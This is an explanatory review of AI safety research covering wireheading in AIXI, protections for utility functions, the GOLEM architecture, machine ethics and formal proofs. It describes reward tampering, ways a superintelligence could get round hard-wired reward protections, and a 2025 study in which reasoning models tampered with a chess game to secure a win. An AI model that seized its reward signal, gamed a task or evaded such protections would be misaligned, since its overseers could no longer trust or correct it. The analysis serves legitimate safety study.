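Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the argument works better as a warning than as a statement of what must happen. They compare it to supply and demand curves, which are useful even though they simplify how people behave. A designer can start from Omohundro's model and explain why a particular system would behave differently. This view seems right and is close to Omohundro's own definition of a drive. Designers would still have to specify a better goal.

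### AIXI and wireheading

An obvious way to avoid writing down a complicated goal is to reward the machine when it does well. The standard model of a perfect reward-seeker is AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far and gives a program of length l bits a weight of 2^(−l). A program ten bits shorter than another gets about 1,000 times the weight, so simple explanations dominate. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all these programs.

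Heinisch notes in *Universal agents and utility functions* that nobody can build AIXI because it needs infinite computing power. But theorists can use it to ask what an agent would do if prediction and planning were no obstacle.

AIXI's utility is the reward signal itself, so it could gain more by taking control of the signal than by doing its task. Suppose a household robot can receive up to 1 point per step, and cleaning well earns 0.8. Over 100 steps, cleaning earns 80 points. If the robot could take control of the signal by spending 10 steps without reward, it could then set the reward to 1 for the other 90 steps and earn 90 points. A reward maximiser would therefore take control. Over 20 steps it would clean, because cleaning earns 16 points and tampering only 10. The two options earn the same over 50 steps. The same robot can therefore behave well in a short test and badly over a longer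 period, with no change in its goal.

This is called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and lost interest in food and water. Omohundro's reasoning about shutdown applies to a wireheading machine too, because its owners could still switch it off or take back the signal. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* lists killing people to protect the reward channel as one of the outcomes.

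Everitt and Hutter (2016) later proposed a repair in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent uses rewards to learn a utility function instead of maximising the rewards themselves, and they constrain its actions so that it has no incentive to wirehead.

### Yampolskiy: protecting the utility function

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, found only two historical examples of wireheading by machines. Both came from Eurisko, a late-1970s program that could change its own rules and goals. Once, it rated making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and so did nothing for the rest of the night. Another time, a rule gained a high rating by adding itself to the list of rules responsible for successes.

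Eurisko's creator, Doug Lenat, responded by putting the code that judged success where the program couldn't change it. Yampolskiy thinks this would work for systems below human level, but doubts that it or the alternatives would hold a superintelligence:

| Protection | Yampolskiy's objection |
| --- | --- |
| Hide, encrypt or hard-wire the reward function | The system could break the protection, or persuade someone else to remove it |
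| Undo any changes after a short time | The system could make one temporary change after another |
| Make the system indifferent to changes in its goals | It could still get round this through indirect actions or other agents |
| Let competition weed out wireheading systems | A single dominant superintelligence would have no competitors |
| Let the system learn its utility function | It might learn to value the wrong thing |

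Many researchers thought a sufficiently intelligent agent would protect its goals without any of this. Omohundro's example was a chess machine that keeps a count of its wins. If its utility depends on winning games, and its model of the world represents games correctly, it will predict that raising the count wins no games and will leave the count alone. AIXI lacks this protection because its utility depends on the reward signal instead of on what the signal measures.

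Yampolskiy objects that no agent can perfectly predict the effects of changing itself. He argues that an agent that judges 99% of changes correctly and makes trillions of decisions a second will go astray as soon as someone turns it on. This overstates the problem, because few of those decisions would be about rewriting its goals, and a cautious agent could refuse any change it wasn't sure about. Even so, small risks accumulate. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, a million changes carry about a 63% chance of at least one.

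Yampolskiy also discusses machines that follow instructions too literally. A machine told to make everyone happy might give everyone drugs, or kill everyone so that nobody is unhappy. He suggests developing an unambiguous language for giving orders, but he also says that the chance of a critical mistake grows as a request becomes more formal, which makes this a weak solution. He concludes that wireheading and literalness both remain largely unsolved.

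### Hibbard: learn first, then act

Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), which won the safety prize, tries to base utility on the state of the world instead of on a signal. People can't write down their values accurately, so a machine would have to learn them. But learning them well requires a powerful machine, which might be dangerous before it has finished, so Hibbard proposes using two agents.

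The first agent only learns. It watches people for a period that its designers set, and looks for the program q that best explains the history h of what it has seen. Hibbard defines this as the program with the highest value of

P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|)

where P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce that history and |q| is its length in bits. Unlike AIXI's calculation, this search is finite. A simple table that lists the whole history reproduces it with certainty, so no program longer than the table can score higher. Hibbard also proves that the agent will report its model accurately and do nothing else. The history is already over when it makes the report, so it can't improve its score by influencing anyone.

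The second agent acts in the world. It uses its model of each person to rate possible futures from 0 to 1, then averages the ratings, giving extra weight to helping the worst off. It judges the future by people's present values, because otherwise it could raise its score by changing what people want. It counts only people who already exist, so that it has no incentive to create people who are easy to please.

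Hibbard's plan has a serious gap at the start. The first agent can't learn much from passive observation, so he has "many safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" talk to people on its behalf, but anyone who could build those surrogates would already have solved much of the problem of making AI safe.

Hibbard admits there is no proof that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but argues that it wouldn't cause human extinction, because every sane person would rate extinction near zero. This doesn't follow when the agent is choosing between actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose the present world has a rating of 0.5, and some action has a 95% chance of raising this to 0.6 and a 5% chance of causing extinction, rated 0. The action's expected rating is 0.57, so the agent takes it.

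The method also depends on an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves trying to dry their hair.

Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, says the prize paper is largely forgotten but its ideas are very close to those in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell also wanted machines to serve human preferences, to start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and to learn them from human behaviour. Hibbard concedes that the agent in the 2012 paper cannot practically be computed.

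### Potapov and Rodionov: learning values while growing up

Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, object to Hibbard's two stages. They argue that the learning stage can never be complete because new people with unknown values will be born. Hibbard partly anticipates this by having the second agent relearn its model periodically. Potapov and Rodionov also think an "infant" AI needs less protection than Hibbard gives it, since it doesn't yet understand the world well enough to form dangerous plans.

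They would use rewards only to start the process. Trusted adults reward the young agent, and it learns which states of the world are valuable and keeps pursuing them after the rewards stop. They tested this in a small simulated world with ten levels of five states each. Ordinary rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, but one action carried a "social" penalty of 100. After a training period they changed the ordinary rewards and, for some agents, turned the penalty off. The table gives the percentage of bad states in each case.

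| Environment | Penalty still on | Penalty off | Penalty off, agent uses remembered values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed outcomes | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Random outcomes | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Random outcomes, more regular layout | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

The remembered values worked about as well as a permanent penalty. This is encouraging, but the agent faced the same danger throughout and had no way to tamper with its rewards. The experiment shows that an agent can retain a lesson after the reward used to teach it is gone, but not that it would apply the lesson to a new kind of danger.

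In another experiment, an agent had to work out what a second agent valued without seeing its rewards. The first agent repeated an action in a given state and watched how often that state came up again, assuming the second agent would steer towards situations it liked. The second agent ended up with almost the same rewards as when the first could see its values directly. This would be harder with people, because they often return to places they dislike, such as work. The method also assumes that the "mature" agents have good values. Potapov and Rodionov leave open how to combine the values of agents who disagree.

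### Ben Goertzel's GOLEM

Ben Goertzel addressed the problem of how a machine that rewrites itself can keep its original goals. He called a machine that keeps them "steadfast". He proposed GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, a structure that could surround many kinds of AGI system.

Goertzel had sketched a design with the same main parts in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), named after a friend's joke that the machine needed a traditional Chinese parent to nag it about its goals. It handles a proposed change as follows:

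1. A Searcher looks for new programs that might run the system.
2. A Predictor estimates which futures each program would lead to.
3. A Goal Evaluator, which the system can't change, scores those futures against the original goals.
4. A fixed Metaprogram installs the program with the highest expected score.

A fixed Tester also checks each candidate Predictor against records of the past. One of the goals is to preserve this whole arrangement, so the system should reject changes that would undermine it.

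Goertzel thought steadfastness was probably provable if the Goal Evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He considered the first condition the hard problem, because someone has to keep the goals sensible as the world changes while preserving their spirit. Testing Predictors on past data is another weak point, since a radically new program may have effects unlike any on record.

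When a reader asked about wireheading, Goertzel replied that the system could do it only by changing the fixed structure or the Goal Evaluator. That answer seems incomplete, because a system might leave the evaluator intact and feed it misleading information. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) still presents GOLEM as a relatively safe design and quotes Goertzel's hunch that such systems would tend towards compassion more than wireheading.

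Goertzel has since become more doubtful about fixed parts. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) lists the Metaprogram, Tester and Goal Evaluator among the potentially fixed parts of GOLEM. But in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel doubts that unchangeable components or guardian systems will be viable at human level or beyond, because the adaptable parts would often find ways around the fixed ones, and the system might bribe or persuade others to alter them. This is a serious objection to GOLEM, though he doesn't direct it at GOLEM by name. He now prefers to build the aim of changing goals slowly, or not at all, into the system's own motivation, and accepts that this gives no absolute guarantee.

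### Would a superintelligence have goals?

All these repairs assume an agent that pursues goals. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller objects that a superintelligence might have no goals or individuality, perhaps because it lacks consciousness, desires or a body. He adds that critics of AI such as Dreyfus and Searle had given reasons to think AI was unlikely to develop towards full agency. He also asks whether anything can have goals, as opposed to a technical utility function, without being able to feel pleasure and pain. If goals require those feelings, a machine with goals would deserve moral consideration.

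The objection is stronger against talk of machines "wanting" things than against the mathematics, which requires only a system that reliably selects actions by their expected results. Hibbard had already replaced the word "drives" with "unintended instrumental actions" for this reason. Müller is still right that nobody had shown AI systems would be agents of this kind. Companies have since chosen to build agents because customers want systems that can carry out long tasks.

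### Evidence from recent models

*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* tested Omohundro's chess example fairly directly in 2025. Researchers at Palisade Research told language models to win against a strong chess engine. Models trained to reason at length, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, often tampered with the game without any suggestion that they should. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

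This shows that a model may follow a harmless instruction literally but in a way its user didn't intend. The behavior is closer to the literalness Yampolskiy describes than to the drives Omohundro describes, because the models didn't gather resources for later or resist shutdown. It is also evidence against assuming that a capable system will care more about actually winning than about having a win recorded.

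All the models received the same harmless goal, but only some tampered with the game unprompted. This also fits the view of Armstrong and colleagues that bad behaviour is possible but depends on the system.

A model breaking into an outside system during a cybersecurity test would also be weak evidence for Omohundro's mechanism, because breaking in would be close to the assigned task. His robot would have to break in as a means to a goal unrelated to computer security.

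A test of self-protection has to threaten a model with shutdown, and models may notice that the threat is staged. *Propensity Inference* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played an AI system at a defence company that planned to decommission it at 5 p.m. The model correctly concluded that this was a test and refused to take part. The researchers still counted the run as unsanctioned behaviour because the model hadn't reported a security incident in the scenario to a human. Its refusal is little evidence of what it would do if it believed the shutdown was real.

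## Machine ethics, mathematical proof and the moral status of emulations

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage (2014) doubts that giving a machine better goals, as Hibbard, Goertzel and the others tried to do, can be enough to make it safe. Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral principles into how a machine makes decisions. Brundage thinks it may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but can't guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. He adds that even a complete technical solution would not ensure that intelligent machines were good for society.

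### Why an ethical machine may not be enough

The first ethical problem is that the designers have to tell the machine what counts as a better outcome. If it ranks outcomes by total welfare, it ranks 100 million people with barely tolerable lives, worth 1 each, above a million people with a welfare of 80 each, because the totals are 100 million and 80 million. If it ranks them by average welfare, it ranks ten very happy people above a million slightly less happy ones. Most people dislike both answers. Ethicists have proved several impossibility theorems about such conflicts, and Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes them as a reason not to give an AGI a utility function at all. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson similarly doubts that a single number can capture how good an outcome is. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*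 (2023) applies his work to machines.

A machine with the right ethical theory would still have to apply it. Comparing every plan of 20 steps, with ten options at each step, means considering 10^20 plans, which would take about 3,200 years at a billion plans a second. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) treats such problems formally and finds most of them intractable. Designers can use shortcuts, but a machine that relies on them will sometimes choose an action the theory would count as wrong. Tolmeijer (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, describes Utilibot, a proposed household robot whose designer used ethical theory as the standard for a right decision but not as the procedure for reaching one, because the full calculation would be too complex.

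*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) describes a decision that no algorithm can get right in every possible case, even with all the information and unlimited time. A robot guards a programmer who has written a control program. The robot must release her to install the program if it works, but keep her in custody if it is malicious. In practice the robot could refuse to install anything unless the programmer supplied a proof that the program was safe. It would then never install a malicious program, though it would sometimes detain an innocent programmer.

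*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) objects that disagreement about extreme dilemmas is no reason to reject machine ethics, since many machines will never face one. For example, Ethel, a system for overseeing elderly patients' medication, needs little information beyond when a dose is due, how much harm missing it could do and how quickly that harm builds up. This is a good answer to people who reject the whole field, but Brundage does not reject it. It also helps much less with AGI, which by definition is not limited to a narrow job.

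Brundage's claim about society would hold even if all these problems were solved, because some developers could still leave ethics out of their machines, and people could use well-behaved machines for bad purposes. A machine's own moral views could also be frightening. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) imagines AGIs that decide on moral grounds to eliminate all of humanity except one "Noah" family.

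Developers now train general-purpose models on written principles. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies mostly on judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions, and doesn't commit the model to a single ethical theory. This partly answers the objection about the nature of ethics, because the model can handle ordinary cases without anyone resolving the hard ones. The approach also avoids explicit calculation, though trained judgement is a shortcut too and may fail in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic doesn't claim that the approach guarantees good behaviour. It asks the model to put supporting human oversight above its other values, because training might have given it bad values without anyone noticing. That seems a sensible response to Brundage, but it concedes his main point. A constitution for one company's models also can't determine what other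 companies build or what people do with the results.

### Kornai's failure rate

András Kornai, of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, wanted the kind of guarantee that Brundage thought impossible. He began with safety engineering, where designers of radioactive equipment try to keep its emissions several orders of magnitude below natural background radiation. For extinction, he took the background rate to be one event every 10^8 years, based on the five great mass extinctions of the past half billion years. If the next one killed a billion people, that would average ten deaths a year, compared with about 500 from hornet, wasp and bee stings.

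The threat he considers is an AGI that "pushes the wrong button" because of an error. If it performs N logical operations a year, and each has a probability p of a fatal error, it will make about N × p fatal errors a year. To stay below the background, it needs

N × p < 10^(−8), or p < 10^(−8) / N

To avoid guessing how fast computers will become, Kornai assumes the physical limit of one operation per Planck time (about 5.4 × 10^(−44) seconds). He puts this at 10^56 operations a year, which allows one error in 10^64 operations. The figure of 10^56 seems to be a slip, because a year contains only about 6 × 10^50 Planck times. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumed speed.

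| Assumed speed of one processor | Operations a year | Tolerable failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planck limit, Kornai's figure | 10^56 | 1 in 10^64 |
| Planck limit, corrected | 6 × 10^50 | 1 in 6 × 10^58 |
| A billion operations a second | 3 × 10^16 | 1 in 3 × 10^24 |

Even the last figure is far beyond the precision of physics. Physicists know the electron's g-factor, a measure of its magnetism and one of the best-measured quantities in science, to about one part in 10^12. Kornai concludes that only mathematics can provide the guarantee.

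The arithmetic doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the precision of a measurement is different from the reliability of a machine. Engineers often build systems that are more reliable than their parts. If three parts each fail independently once in 10^10 operations, and the system follows the majority, it goes wrong only about three times in 10^20. The main danger is then an event that disables all three together. A commenter on *Bounding the impact of AGI*, a LessWrong post with extracts from the conference version, asked whether Kornai had overlooked this feature of component failure. Another objected that he counts deaths and ignores future generations, but this doesn't affect the limit, which depends only on how often extinctions happen. A third warned that excessive caution can increase risk, which could be true here if a fairly safe AGI would prevent other catastrophes.

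Kornai doesn't think ordinary mathematics is reliable enough. He estimates at least one error per million papers, based on three documented errors in at most three million mathematics and physics papers. He therefore wants the proof to be short and checked by computer. The computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem in group theory took 15 people, many of them part-time, six years and runs to about 170,000 lines. The one for the first Sylow theorem, also in group theory, took two people two weeks and runs to 350 lines. Kornai thinks most people who know the Sylow proof would bet their lives on it for $100.

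Even a perfect proof about a program wouldn't give a physical machine a failure rate as low as one in 10^64, because the proof doesn't keep the computer running correctly. Kornai himself notes that a large enough gamma-ray burst can always reset part of a machine's memory.

### Gewirth's argument

What Kornai hoped to prove was an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, from *Reason and Morality* (1978). It is supposed to show that any rational agent that acts for purposes must respect the freedom and well-being of other such agents. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

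1. I do something voluntarily, for a purpose.
2. I therefore regard the purpose as good, by my own definition of "good".
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them, so that others ought not to take them away.
6. Other agents with purposes have the same right.
7. Every agent with purposes has this right.

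If the argument works, it applies to an AGI with any utility function. Kornai compares this to squaring the circle with ruler and compass, which no machine can do, whatever its intelligence or goals. The argument would then give him an answer to Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. He also notes that the third step is close to Omohundro's view that almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself. Omohundro's chess robot concludes that it should stop its owner from unplugging it, but Gewirth's agent reasons that it must respect its owner's rights.

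The standard objection is that valuing my own freedom doesn't commit me to valuing yours. Two chess players each have a reason to win, and each can see that the other has the same kind of reason, but neither has a reason to let the other win. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a version of this objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Likewise, the chess robot could recognize that its owner needs to stay alive as much as it needs to keep running, and kill the owner anyway, without contradicting itself.

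Gewirth and his main defender, Deryck Beyleveld, reply that the agent has claimed a right, which is more than a want. It claims the right simply because it is an agent with purposes. If that is enough to give it the right, then every other agent with purposes has the same right, and the agent would contradict itself by denying this.

The reply is sound if the agent has to claim a right at step 5, but the critics deny this, and they look right. "I need this" seems to support "I will resist anyone who takes it" and not "you ought to leave it alone".

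Kornai hoped to replace the dispute with a formal proof. In 2018, David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalised the argument in Isabelle, a program for checking proofs. They showed that the conclusion follows from the premises they wrote down, but a critic can still reject those premises.

Kornai admits that even a flawless proof would leave difficulties. An AGI might not count people as agents with purposes, much as people don't count goldfish. It might also understand the proof and ignore it. The comparison with squaring the circle fails here, because no agent can square the circle but many act against principles they accept. In response, Kornai hopes someone will find a further theorem showing that any reasoning system more powerful than one that proves Gewirth's principle must also prove it. The most capable AGIs would then respect people's rights and restrain the others. He calls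 these ideas speculative. They also assume that an AGI's conduct follows from its logic, which is a poor description of today's language models, since a model can recite Gewirth's argument perfectly without being compelled to act on it.

### Proving that particular systems are safe

In Omohundro's Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy, engineers first build limited systems and prove them safe, then use those systems to help design and check more powerful ones. *Risks of general artificial intelligence* presents the strategy as a call for formal methods. The proofs concern what a particular machine can do, so the strategy doesn't depend on whether the machine finds morality convincing.

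In 2012 the obvious objection was that proofs about even modest programs took skilled people years. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark answered that AI should find the proofs. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, so people can let a powerful, untrusted AI search for a proof and then check it with a small program they trust. The commenters on Kornai's paper had asked who would prove the provers correct. This approach largely answers them, because the checker is small enough for people to examine thoroughly.

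Both men also contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, which lists three requirements for a safety guarantee. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The second is a specification of which effects are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

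AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026, found with Claude, is about 100 times as long as the Feit–Thompson proof, which took 15 people six years. It is far too long for people to verify themselves, as Kornai required. That requirement now looks too strict, because a small checker can examine every line.

The Lean and Mathlib communities still had to confirm that the computer had checked the right statement. This was manageable because mathematicians had agreed for over a century on how to state the hypothesis. Nobody has an equivalent statement of "safe". For example, if a robot gives hospital patients their medicine, an AI could probably prove that its software never gives more than the maximum dose in the patient's record. Proving that the robot never harms a patient would require a model of the human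 body, and an assurance that the record is correct and the right person is in the bed. If the model leaves out an allergy, the patient can die even though the proof contains no errors.

The main difficulty is now specifying what a system should do, rather than proving that it does it. Proofs should be most useful where people can state the requirement exactly, as with cryptographic software or limits on which files a program may open. Such proofs would be valuable because they would make it harder for an AI to escape its restrictions by exploiting faulty software. They wouldn't settle how a general-purpose agent should treat people, because people who disagree about ethics would also disagree about what to specify.

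### Could an emulated animal suffer?

All these proposals aim to protect people from machines. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) also asks whether people might harm the machines. Researchers would probably emulate animals before humans, and experiments on an emulated mouse could be cruel if it can feel pain.

Behaviour can't show whether an emulated animal suffers. An accurate emulation of a mouse in pain would squeal and struggle whether or not it felt anything, because it copies the processes that produce this behaviour in a mouse. People who think the mind depends on what the brain does, not what it is made of, will expect the emulation to suffer. Those who agree with Searle will answer that simulating pain doesn't produce it, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Sandberg considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain. His principle of analogy is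 to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal and to treat it accordingly. An experiment that would be too cruel for a live mouse would then be too cruel for an emulated one.

The rule is cautious, but it can discourage researchers from replacing live animals with emulations. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an emulated rat suffers as a real one does. Replacing 100 live rats with 100 emulated ones would cut the expected suffering by 90%, yet under the rule the two experiments are equally bad. But software is easy to copy, and a million runs would cause as much expected suffering as an experiment on 100,000 live rats. The rule may also give early emulations too little protection, because a badly copied brain might suffer in ways that a healthy animal never does.

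The analogy is weakest where emulations can do things that animals can't. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg points out that someone can stop an emulation, delete it or restore it from a backup. An emulation that loses only its memories since the last backup has suffered less than death, and ordinary ethics doesn't settle how bad that is. Gizmodo also asks whether a human emulation would have a right to run at normal speed, so that it could take part in the society around it. These questions also affect safety plans like the one Shulman discussed at Oxford, in which untrusted emulations help to make trustworthy ones. If the emulations are people, testing and deleting them needs moral as well as technical justification.

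A similar dispute about language models broke out in 2026. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* that in October Anthropic banned sustained, needless cruelty towards its models, while calling their moral status highly uncertain. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AIs aren't conscious and don't suffer. Sandberg's rule is little help here, because a language model isn't a copy of any particular animal whose treatment could serve as a guide.
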